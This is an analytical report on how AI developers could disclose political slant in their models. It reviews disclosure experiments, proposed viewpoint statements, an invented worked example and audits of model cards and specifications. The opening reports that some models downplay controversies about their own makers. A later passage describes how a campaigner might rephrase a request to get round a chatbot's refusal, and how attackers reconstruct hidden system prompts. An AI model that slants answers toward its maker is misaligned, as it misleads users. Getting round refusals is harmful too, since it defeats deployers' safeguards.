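Developers may also prefer not to disclose the slants they find in their models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some models downplay controversies about the companies that made them, while many AI companies describe their models as neutral or say they are working towards neutrality. A company has little to gain from announcing that its model is biased in its favor, so a voluntary statement is least likely to mention the slants that benefit the company.

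### Whether disclosure makes matters worse

Experiments on conflicts of interest are the main evidence that honest disclosure can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students estimate the value of coins in a jar. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title as the article, gives the details. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Other students acted as advisers. They examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. The experiment had 147 participants, and the jars held $18.16 on average.

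| What advisers earned more for | Did estimators know? | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error | Estimators' average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset this, and their errors grew. Their average estimate was almost exactly right only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The fall in estimators' earnings was on the edge of statistical significance.

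Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may have felt less obliged to be fair once the estimators had been warned (moral licensing), and they may have inflated their advice because they expected the estimators to discount it (strategic exaggeration).

Because students tended to undervalue the coins, inflated advice could bring their estimates closer to the true value. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 261 people and houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who wanted high estimates suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the main adviser study from the same team's later article, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the advisees' estimates,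 although advisees earned less with disclosure when she combined the results of both studies.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias, for example when advisees can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker reply that those experiments made lies unrealistically easy to detect. A doctor with a conflict of interest can usually claim the advice was honest, and may believe it. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the point applies well to political slant, which is rarely a provable lie.

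In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), disclosing conflicts of interest made advice worse when advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, and better when they could. Advisers helped people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When all advisers had a conflict, their advice was too high by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without. In a second experiment, advisers could choose a payment scheme without a conflict. Of those who would have to disclose a conflict, 33% accepted one, compared with 63% of those who wouldn't. Average advice improved with disclosure, and 35% of advisees came within ten dots of the correct number, compared with 14% without it. In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, but the researchers made sure that advisees noticed when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

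The argument recommends disclosure for slants that developers can't remove, but those resemble the unavoidable conflicts of interest for which disclosure backfired. Disclosure may be more useful for slants that developers can remove, because developers who would have to publish an embarrassing figure have a reason to fix the model first.

The comparison is limited because the advisers stood to earn money and knew what the other person had learned. Publishing a system card doesn't make a finished model exaggerate. Moral licensing would have to affect the developer's staff, who might feel less obliged to correct a slant they had already admitted, and none of these experiments tested that.

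*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, also reports six experiments showing that people can trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. This harmful effect seems less likely with chatbots. Cain and Banker note that the pressure weakens when people can leave quietly, and a chatbot user can close the window without offending anyone.

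*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, another coin-jar experiment by Deck and Tracy, argues that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. AI companies compete too, but a slanted answer may not hurt their reputation. A client who overpays for a jar can count the coins afterwards, whereas someone who reads a slanted summary of a tax proposal may never find out that it was slanted.

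### Two models with identical answers

Suppose two companies release models that give identical answers to every question, but one company labels its model "conservative" and the other labels its model "neutral". The labels would add nothing for someone who had tested both models completely. Most people won't test a model, however, and an accurate label would let them learn its viewpoint without doing so.

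The label also tells users what the company is trying to achieve, so users of identical models can have different grounds for complaint. If a tenant complains that the answers favour landlords, the first company can reply that it never promised anything else, while the second has to investigate. If an update moves the answers to the left, the first company has broken its promise, but the second may have come closer to keeping its own, depending on where the answers were before.

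The labels "neutral" and "conservative" can both accurately describe the same answers only if each is based on a different standard, such as the political centres of the United States and Sweden. By any single standard, at least one label is misleading. If the answers are balanced, "conservative" may lead progressives to dismiss them and conservatives to trust them too readily. If the answers lean right, "neutral" hides this. If they lean left, both labels are wrong.

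Even an accurate label can leave someone worse off. Suppose a city's rent cap would prevent the construction of 900 homes, and two models, one labelled "neutral" and the other "conservative", both put the figure at 1,000, a slight exaggeration in the landlords' favour. A reader who trusts the "neutral" label accepts 1,000 and is wrong by 100. A reader who sees the "conservative" label might subtract 300 to allow for the slant, arrive at 700, and be wrong by 200. She knew from the label which way to adjust the figure, but not by how much. The label also gives her no reason to adjust claims unrelated to the slant, such as the city's population.

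### Many slanted models or a few balanced ones

If every model has some slant, one response is to have many models and let people compare them. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity. They draw on the marketplace of ideas, which they trace to a 1919 opinion by US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, and on the press, where readers can compare newspapers with different outlooks. This approach depends on disclosure, because it works only if people know which way each model leans. It also needs real variety, which Fisher and colleagues said didn't yet exist because most models leaned liberal.

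They also mention drawbacks, including contradictory answers, the spread of unsafe models, and economic barriers that keep some viewpoints out. A more basic problem is that variety among models doesn't help someone who uses only one. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their views, so many users might choose a model that agrees with them and never consult another.

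Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everybody trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. In their data, people gave an average approval score of about 0.745 to answers that took their side, 0.475 to answers that took the other side, and 0.685 to balanced answers. As a rough estimate, offering just a conservative and a liberal model would win higher average approval than the balanced model only if more than 78% of people used the one that agreed with them. Most people would then be avoiding the other side's model, which would defeat the purpose of having a variety.

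This is a reason to keep some widely used models that aim for balance, but not to make every model balanced. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for designing AI for advocacy. The same underlying model can also serve both purposes. Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on its own platforms but lets companies that build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A public broadcaster and a tenants' union could both use Claude, but the union's members would need a label more, because they might otherwise mistake a model configured for advocacy for a general assistant.

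An openly partisan model might even win its opponents' trust. Stray and colleagues note that a mediator closely connected to one side of a conflict can sometimes be effective, and suggest that researchers look for an AI equivalent. For example, landlords might consult the tenants' union's chatbot if it was open about siding with tenants and reliably got the law right.

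## What a disclosure should contain

A disclosure could include how large a model's slant is, which subjects it affects and whether anyone has measured it. Readers can't learn these things from a one-word label such as "conservative". Researchers have proposed several kinds of fuller disclosure, which differ mainly in whether they describe the people who made a model or the answers it gives.

### Existing proposals

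Ludovico Conti and Peter Seele's *Reflexivity and Positionality Statements* (2025) adapts the positionality statement, a practice from the social sciences, to AI. The statement would draw on what programmers disclose about their own views and tell end users about "the residual and inherited biases that may skew algorithmic outputs" (quoted by Murray-Rust and colleagues). The article's subtitle calls the problem "second-level arbitrariness", a term based on the philosopher Robert Nozick's distinction between applying a standard unevenly, which is first-level bias, and bias in the choice of the standard, which is second-level. Second-level bias is arbitrary if nobody intended it.

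The broadcaster's election guide searched only the manifestos of parties with seats in parliament. If it gave one of those parties less space than the rest, anyone could count the words and complain. But the count wouldn't reveal the slant in the rule itself, which left out a new party. Asking the builders about their assumptions might expose the rule, unless they all took it for granted. A model developer's programmers also can't explain the assumptions of another company that later writes the system prompt.

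Fisher and colleagues concentrate more on the model's answers. Under their version of system transparency, developers would disclose the results of political bias tests, the system prompt, and possible sources of bias. They suggest condensing this into a "Political Nutrition Label", like the one on food. The label would place the model on several scales, such as economic policy, social policy and attitude to the establishment, rather than give it a single score. It would also describe the training data and the make-up of the teams that built, rated and tested the model. Users would pick a country and a language, because a model's slant can vary with either. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) similarly recommends a model card with bias measurements, along with disclosures about training data, design choices and feedback processes.

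Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, wrote ten questions for examining what developers publish about fine-tuning. Three cover what a model's objectives are, who chose them, and which takes priority when two conflict. The others cover the preference data, including how the developer recruited and trained annotators, how it selected the prompts they saw, and whether it discarded any of their answers. Chalkidis designed the questions for an outside auditor, but a developer could answer them itself.

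| Proposal | Who writes it | Main readers | Where a slant comes from | What the slant is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti and Seele's positionality statement | Programmers contribute their reflections | End users | Programmers' assumptions and political biases | Biases that the system inherited or that remain in it |
| Fisher and colleagues' list and label | The developer, perhaps to criteria from a government or civil society group | Users choosing a model | Training data, teams, raters | Test results on several scales, by country and language |
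| *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* | The model's provider | Users | Training data, design choices, feedback processes | Measurements in a model card |
| Chalkidis's ten questions | An outside auditor, from the developer's documents | Researchers and critics | Whoever chose the objectives; annotators, prompts and filtering | Objectives and their priority, without measurements |

Fisher and colleagues' list and Chalkidis's questions do not cover whom a model is for, whom its output affects, what a deployer changed, or where to complain. Omitting deployers is serious because most people use a finished product, not a bare model. Murray-Rust and colleagues found that deployers, too, rarely publish statements about the overall position of their systems, including what they inherited from the layers they are built on.

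Documentation for datasets offers a partial model. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei et al., 2021) describes a Hugging Face template that asks for the contact details of at least one person who can answer questions. The template is also written for people who are affected by a dataset but never use it. These readers may not know the technical vocabulary, so the information is meant to be clear and easy to find.

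### A minimum set of fields

A minimum statement should include every field whose contents could change what a reader does. At least seven fields meet that test.

| Field | Question it lets a reader answer |
|---|---|
| Audience and excluded audience | Did the company build this for people like me, and whom did it leave out? |
| Affected people | Could the answers have consequences for me even if I never use it? |
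| Origin of data and raters | Whose writing and whose judgments did the model learn from? |
| Intended stance by type of topic | Is this answer a fault or the company's policy? |
| Measured stance, with method, language, date and version | Does the product do what the company intends, in my language and in the version I have? |
| Deployer's changes | Which statements about the underlying model still hold for this product? |
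| Responsibility and complaints | Who must correct the answer or the statement if it is wrong? |

The entry on raters should state their role as well as their ages and nationalities, because companies give raters very different roles. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three. In the first, called extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. In the second, their answers are evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, raters have authority, so their decision gives the company a reason to act even if its staff disagree.

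A disclosure should include how the company selected its raters and used their answers, as well as where the raters came from. Suppose a company announces that its raters came from forty countries. If it used their answers as evidence of opinion in those countries, the list of countries shows whose views shaped the model. But if it kept only raters who matched an answer key from headquarters, the raters were reproducing headquarters' opinions, wherever they lived.

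The instructions to raters can show which role the company had in mind. Asking "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, where raters stand in for the designers. Asking whether most people would find an answer offensive suggests that raters are providing evidence of community standards. The statement should quote the instructions or link to them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) does this for Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Its annotators had to rely solely on their own opinions, so they were clearly not standing in for the designers.

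The statement should also explain how the company filtered the ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and reversed some majority verdicts.

A disclosure should state the intended stance separately for different types of topic, because no single rule suits them all. Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with a flowchart that sorts requests first by whether the user wants information or an opinion, then by whether the request forces a viewpoint on the model and whether people commonly debate the matter. A question about where to vote gets a direct answer, and one about gun control gets several viewpoints. A question about whether slavery should exist also gets a direct answer, because hardly anyone defends slavery.

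Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the older models that Fisher and colleagues tested, presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers about rights from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under the flowchart's rules, it should have answered directly, but those answers would have been consistent with a promise of balance on every subject. The developer should also state whether balance or accuracy takes priority, since a balanced account of a false claim may be inaccurate. Chalkidis found that developers rarely explain how they resolve such conflicts.

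The measured stance has to come from tests, not from asking the model about itself. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared where ChatGPT placed itself politically with where people who gave the same answers to 16 questions on politics and economics placed themselves, and found that the placements differed significantly.

Publishing the raters' instructions beside the test results would also let outsiders check whether a model behaves as those instructions specified. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method, notes that outsiders can't currently do this for commercial models.

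Whoever chooses the tests can influence the result. Fisher and colleagues consider letting governments require a label, as the US government does for food, but warn that a ruling party could demand a score for how much a model supports the country's leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have less money and usually depend on companies to cooperate. If a disclosure names its tests and who wrote them, critics can at least object to them.

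The deployer's entry should cover the system prompt, the documents the product searches, and any further training. For products meant to persuade, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) proposes disclosing the chatbot's intent and instructions, by analogy with EU rules that require political advertisements to name their sponsors. The last field should name an office or person with the power to correct mistakes, and give an address for complaints.

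### A worked example

The following one-page statement is for a chatbot in Maravia, where people speak Maravian and Sorn. The chatbot, country, organisations and figures are invented.

| Field | Invented statement for Ballot Desk |
|---|---|
| Product and date | Ballot Desk 2.3, a free chatbot from the Maravian Civic Trust that runs on the model Kestrel 4.1. Statement dated November 2, 2026. It expires when the Trust changes the model, system prompt or search sources, and no later than May 2, 2027. |
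| Audience | Adults in Maravia who want to know how to vote, how local government works or what parties propose. Not for children, campaign work or legal advice on individual cases. The Trust has not tested it with anyone under 18. |
| Affected people | Candidates and parties it describes; residents who can't vote but depend on the policies it explains; election staff who help people it has misinformed. |
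| Data and raters | It searches election law, the election commission's website and the manifestos of all 14 registered parties, eight of which have no seats in parliament. Kestrel Labs, which trained the model, has not told the Trust who its raters were or what instructions they had. The Trust did no further training. |
| Intended stance | Established facts: a direct answer with a source. Disputed policies: the parties' positions, without a recommendation. False claims: a correction, whichever party makes them. Campaign material: refusal for every party. Accuracy takes priority over balance. |
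| Measured stance | In October 2026, a government supporter and an opposition supporter compared the answers to matching questions about each side's policies. A third reader settled disagreements. In Maravian, 369 of 400 pairs (92%, margin of error 3 points) showed equal treatment. The opposition fared worse in 22 of the other 31. In Sorn, 86 of 100 pairs (margin of error 7 points) showed equal treatment, and the opposition fared worse in 11 of the other 14. |
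| Deployer's changes | The Trust wrote the system prompt and publishes its political instructions in full. It turned off open web search and memory of earlier conversations. |
| Responsibility and complaints | The Trust's head of standards answers complaints within ten working days and publishes corrections. The contact address is on the chatbot's home page. The Maravian Press Council hears appeals. |

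The Trust could instead have written "for everyone, unbiased". The next table shows what different readers could learn from each version.

| Reader and question | Full statement | "For everyone, unbiased" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher: Is it suitable for a class of 15-year-olds? | No | Implies that it is |
| Leader of a party without seats: Will it search our manifesto? | Yes, if the party is registered | No answer |
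| Opposition voter: Which side do its failures hurt? | More often the opposition | Implies that it has no such failures |
| Sorn speaker: Is it as fair in my language? | Possibly less fair | Implies that it is, without evidence |
| Journalist: Do the tests cover today's version? | Yes, if the version matches and the statement hasn't expired | No answer |
| Candidate: Who will correct a misquotation of my manifesto? | The head of standards | No answer |
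| Researcher: Whose preferences trained the underlying model? | Unknown, because Kestrel Labs hasn't told the Trust | No answer |

The full statement doesn't include the answer to the researcher's question, but it names the company that could provide it. It also has enough detail for the opposition voter to judge how strong the evidence is. If failures were equally likely to hurt either side, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 9 would occur only about 3% of the time. The difference between the two languages could more easily be due to chance, so the Trust would need to test more pairs in Sorn.

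At five minutes a pair, each of the two main readers would spend about 42 hours on the 500 pairs. McMillan-Major and colleagues warn that documentation standards can make publishing harder for inexperienced or underfunded researchers, and a small charity would face the same difficulty. It could reduce the work by sharing a set of questions with other organisations, or by testing fewer pairs and reporting a wider margin of error.

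### Detail and readability

A disclosure with more fields would give more information, but few voters would read it. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) collected 217 parameters from the documentation of 240 open-source projects and sorted them into eight modules to make them easier to navigate. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) identified 43 ethical requirements for model documentation and found that developers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability and neglected fairness and users' autonomy. Both lists could help people write a technical appendix, but they are too long for a single page meant for the public.

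Another problem with dividing the information between a short page and longer documents is that readers may never find the longer ones. *ES-Trace* (2026) used 20 criteria to examine what developers disclose about the ethical sourcing of 26 models that write code. The model cards contained no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and criterion. Searching other documents, such as technical papers, reduced this to 34%, so those documents filled more than a third of the gaps in the cards. The short page should therefore give the main answer to each of the seven questions and link to the evidence.

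Adding a field to a template doesn't ensure that anyone fills it in. Hugging Face provides one for a model's carbon dioxide emissions, but all 26 cards lacked it, even though some technical papers reported emissions. The dataset template that McMillan-Major and colleagues describe makes such gaps visible by starting each section with "More Information Needed", which stays there until somebody replaces it. A reader of a viewpoint disclosure would likewise learn more from "the developer won't say who its raters were" than from a missing row.

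### Privacy of annotators and staff

A detailed description of a small group can identify its members. If a company had twelve raters and only one was a Sorn speaker over 60, her colleagues could recognise her from the published profile. Publishing individual ratings adds to the risk. The Community Alignment project told participants not to include names, addresses or other identifying details, but one annotator completed 249 conversations, and someone who knew that annotator well might recognise them from such a long record of personal opinions.

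Companies can reduce the risk of identifying raters by publishing totals for groups and combining very small ones. But combining groups can hide the minority whose views a reader wants to know about, so an independent auditor might need to see the full data in confidence. Readers can also learn much about how a company used its raters from the raters' instructions, the filtering rules and the overall rate of disagreement, none of which identifies individual raters.

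Conti and Seele's proposal raises the same concern about programmers, whose employer would learn their political opinions. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (2025), a study of research on human-computer interaction, found that researchers often regard positionality statements as box-ticking and that the statements may affect people with marginalised identities. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) discusses policies to protect researchers from the risks of such statements. An anonymous staff survey would protect programmers better than signed statements, though not in a team of three, where answers could be traced to individuals. The minimum statement needs only the decisions the programmers made, such as searching the manifestos of every registered party, and not their politics.

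### System prompts and manipulation

Fisher and colleagues want developers to share system prompts, but companies may hide them to protect trade secrets or prevent attacks. For example, if Ballot Desk's prompt tells it to refuse requests for campaign slogans, a campaigner who reads the prompt might ask for a short poem praising a candidate instead. But secrecy offers limited protection because, as Murray-Rust and colleagues note, people have already reconstructed prompts from running systems. Determined attackers may therefore know the instructions while ordinary users don't.

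A reasonable compromise is to publish every instruction in the system prompt about politics, sources and refusals word for word, and withhold only the parts used to detect attacks. Readers would then have to trust that the withheld parts contain nothing political. An outside auditor could read the whole prompt to confirm this, and the disclosure could give the auditor's name and the date of the audit.

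### Statements that expire

McMillan-Major and colleagues warn that outdated documentation can cause harm because people base decisions on it. They favour "living documents" that a community can correct as it learns more. But if a company can rewrite its viewpoint disclosure without notice, a candidate who complains about an answer from March can't show what the company was promising then. Each version should therefore keep its date and stay available after the next one replaces it.

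The fields also go out of date at different speeds. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that a corpus changes slowly while a system prompt can change at any time. The description of a model's raters can stay accurate as long as the company uses that version of the model, but one new line in the system prompt can invalidate the measured stance. Ballot Desk's statement therefore expires whenever the model, prompt or search sources change. This rule works only if the Trust knows about every change, so its contract should require Kestrel Labs to announce updates or keep the tested version available.

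Repeating all 500 comparisons after every small edit would discourage the Trust from correcting mistakes. The Trust could instead run 100 pairs in Maravian after a minor change and the full test every six months. With a pass rate of about 92%, the short test has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could reveal a large new slant but would probably miss a small one. Until the next full test, the statement should keep the old result with its original version number and report the short test separately.

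## What developers have published

Nearly every popular open model now has a model card, but many cards don't cover when to avoid using the model, and few cover whose judgments shaped it. Large companies also publish behaviour specifications, which contain much of what they say about contested subjects.

### Early audits of model cards

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues examined 132 documents to see whether developers had followed the model card proposal. Fifty came from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub and 28 from companies. The other 30, included for comparison, described GitHub models whose developers hadn't mentioned model cards.

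The researchers first tried to rate how well each document covered a subject, but their ratings differed too much. They switched to 22 yes-or-no questions about whether the information was there. Some answers were still debatable, and in one trial the raters' agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then clarified the three most disputed questions, and one researcher rated all 132 documents.

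More than half of the documents described intended uses, but only 35% discussed bias or ethics, 32% covered when not to use the model, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems. None of the audit's 22 questions was specifically about intended users, so the results don't show how many developers named an audience.

A "yes" could also mean very little. One card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which shows that it handles Dutch text but not whether it suits news, reviews or transcribed speech. Nvidia's card for a model that detects people, bags and faces was much more useful. It stated that the model might miss objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and people photographed in the dark.

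Hugging Face displays each model's description file as a "Model Card", whatever the file contains. Only one of the 50 cards from the site discussed bias or ethics. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the 50 on behalf of the models' creators. On average, the 50 cards were about as informative as the GitHub documents that never mentioned the format, so the name alone evidently did little to change what developers wrote.

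Bhat and colleagues thought developers needed reminders while they were still building a model, so they made a plug-in that displays the model card's sections beside the programmer's code. They tested it with 16 people. Participants considered ethical concerns more deliberately when they had the plug-in, but a small laboratory test can't show whether a company's staff would do the same close to a release date.

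Weixin Liang and colleagues later analysed about 32,000 Hugging Face model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites their 2024 study, among others, as evidence that developers often neglect the optional sections on bias, risks and limitations.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found that roughly 60 of 100 Hugging Face model cards included out-of-scope uses. This is nearly double the earlier 32%, but the two teams used different sampling methods and criteria, so the figures don't establish that documentation improved. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and test scores. About 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

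Even when a developer provides the information, readers may struggle to find it. The 100 cards had 947 different section names in total, and usage information appeared under 97 headings. Someone comparing ten models for a school would have to read all ten cards in full, because searching for "intended use" would miss many relevant passages.

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. They searched the documentation for safety-related keywords and recorded whether each model had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may and may not do with the model.

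| What the documentation included | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| A licence | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 75.2% |
| A reference to an acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

A keyword search counts even a sentence as vague as "may generate harmful content". Still, only 183 of the 500 models had any keyword about harmful bias or about homogenization, the risk that models make everyone's output more alike. This fits Puhlfürß's conclusion, based partly on just ten model cards, that developers neglect fairness.

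Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many such keywords a model's documentation had. Bhat and colleagues had also found that Hugging Face's most popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Users apparently put little pressure on developers to write more. The company that made the model mattered far more than downloads did. Meta and Google used many more of the keywords than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

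Alibaba's documents also conflict about who may use Qwen. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it, so a company that downloads Qwen might never learn that the policy forbids its planned use. Most of the Qwen models in the sample have the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives anyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the model. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence often overrides a separate policy.

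The same researchers describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, or on another model's judgments of which answer is better, but they rarely disclose this in any standard way. People who build on the new model can't tell whether its patterns of refusal or its moral assumptions came from its own developer or the earlier model's.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

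The most detailed comparison of companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

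The final average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall may be partly due to changes in the test, because the researchers replaced or changed all but nine of the indicators and made several stricter. But companies also became less cooperative. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web page from Stanford's foundation model centre, CRFM, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

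Three groups of indicators are relevant to audience and viewpoint. The first, on data acquisition, includes the instructions a company gave the people who produced its data, where they live, and how it pays them. The second covers how the model should behave, including whether the company has published a default system prompt. The third covers the acceptable use policy, including who may use the model. The table shows how many of the available points six of the companies earned for the models they offered in 2025.

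| Company and model | Data acquisition | Model behaviour | Acceptable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 75% | 80% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 75% | 40% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 75% | 60% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 75% | 60% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 67% | 69% |

Companies were much more willing to describe how a model should behave than the data and labour used to train it. Copyright lawsuits explain some of this secrecy, since a list of sources could help plaintiffs, but they are a weaker excuse for withholding the instructions given to annotators. IBM earned every point for data acquisition, so a commercial developer can disclose how it acquires data.

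Even if a company got a full score on the Index, readers wouldn't know much about whose views its model learned. The indicator on data workers covers their pay, location and labour protections, but not their opinions or how often they disagreed. The Index also has no indicator for a model's intended users. Its indicators do cover who may use the model, how many people use the company's products, and which businesses and governments are the largest customers.

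Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those selling to both businesses and consumers. They suggest that business customers demand information because they take on some of a model's risks, while consumers are less able to act on details about training data. If so, people who ask chatbots about elections get less documentation than companies that use models for non-political tasks such as processing invoices.

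xAI scored very differently in the two 2025 audits. It got 14 points out of 100 in the Index, tying for last place, and about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues, who ranked it among the best developers. They gave 45% of their marks to dangerous capabilities and safety tests, which xAI's card for Grok 4.1 covered at length. They also had three language models judge the results of a web search, whereas people did the scoring for the Index. Neither total is a good measure of viewpoint disclosure. A developer that never mentions its intended users loses only two points out of 100 in Mamirov and colleagues' scheme.

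### What the largest developers say about audience

Developers of general-purpose models rarely describe an intended audience in detail, but they make narrower statements about particular products or age groups. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, which covered a family of models that has since been superseded, described the smallest "thinking" version as made for developers. This identifies an intended audience, but mainly distinguishes customers who buy access for their software from people who use ChatGPT.

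IBM advertises its Granite models for "enterprise AI", with an emphasis on security and governance. This description identifies businesses as the intended customers, but it doesn't cover how the models treat people such as an employee whose manager uses Granite to summarise performance reviews.

Companies address age more directly than any other user characteristic. Google says it requires additional testing and safeguards before it releases a product to people under 18. OpenAI has separate Under-18 Principles, which add protections to the rules that apply to everyone. Parents can get some idea of each company's intentions from these statements, but to decide whether a particular chatbot suits a twelve-year-old, they would also need to know which tests it had passed and the ages of the children in those tests.

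OpenAI concedes in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) that its default settings "will not work for all users and contexts". This is more candid than describing a model as suitable for everyone, but readers have to work out which users OpenAI meant.

Developers give even less attention to the people their models affect. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) tracks how well 13 organisations publicly document their models' effects, and describes progress as uneven. It also warns that companies increasingly share such information only in private. A regulator might then know which groups a model had harmed without those groups finding out.

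### What specifications say about contested subjects

OpenAI's Model Spec is the most openly explained of these specifications. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company describes how it writes the document and says the main readers are people, not the model. It wants users, researchers and policymakers to be able to debate how models should behave.

The Spec sorts instructions by how easily someone can override them:

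| Kind of instruction | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Nothing a user or deployer writes | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| User-level default | An explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction or a hint from the context | Not swearing, until a user asks for a realistic pirate |

The middle row matters most for political questions. Suppose someone writes an angry, slang-filled message about landlords and asks whether the city should cap rents. The model may match the informal tone, because tone is only a guideline. It should not treat the anger as a request to side with tenants, because only an explicit instruction can override objectivity. If the same person asks for a speech in favour of a rent cap, the model can write one, because that request is an explicit instruction.

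OpenAI gives a sensible reason for the distinction. When a user explicitly requests a different stance, the change is visible, whereas a model that guesses could drift unnoticed towards the user's opinions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already used political debate to explain why a model needs defaults, since it must reconcile a neutral stance with a request to argue.

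The rule protects users less when someone else gives the explicit instruction. A deployer can change the model's point of view for everyone who uses its product. The tenants' union could do this and tell its members, but a company that owned rental property could also do it in a "housing advice" chatbot without telling anyone. Both would be changing a default that OpenAI designed to be adjustable, so the company's users couldn't learn from the Spec alone whose viewpoint their chatbot reflects.

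OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment is unusually specific, and a leaked or published prompt could show that OpenAI had broken it. It doesn't apply to other companies' products, and it doesn't rule out a slant that nobody at OpenAI intended.

The Spec also includes positions that some people would dispute. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI's preferred answer provides it. An answer that first requires the user to justify selling tobacco counts as a violation, because OpenAI wants models to respect intellectual freedom and avoid judging people. A public health campaigner might think the model should at least mention lung cancer. She can see from the example that omitting a warning is company policy rather than an oversight, and a statement of intended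 viewpoint should make that clear.

Anthropic similarly treats even-handedness as a default that companies building on Claude can change. It earned all four of the Index's points for model behaviour in 2025, so it had published the default system prompt for at least one of its products. Outsiders could therefore read instructions like the ones it added on political even-handedness. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each missed one of the four points.

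Companies' cards for individual models tend to focus on topics other than political viewpoint. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed five developers' documentation and did not list political viewpoint among the main emphases of any of them. Google's emphases for Gemini 3 included training data and sustainability, Meta's for Llama 4 included energy use and safeguards, and xAI's for Grok 4.1 concerned refusals and resistance to attack. OpenAI's for GPT-5 included tests of deception and flattery, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 included research on the model's inner workings. These lists show where developers put most of their effort and don't cover everything they wrote, since Anthropic's later cards do contain a couple of pages on political viewpoint.

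### Whose values the companies consulted

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and many more from research, safety, legal, communications and other departments have reviewed it. A broad group from these departments approves the final text. This description indicates the contributors' professions but not their nationalities or political views.

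OpenAI also collects outside opinions through feedback forms, published criticism and what it calls collective alignment, a programme for gathering public input. It says it has made many changes in response. Such consultation can reveal assumptions that everyone at a company shares. But its influence is hard to judge unless the company reports who took part, what they disagreed about and which suggestions it rejected.

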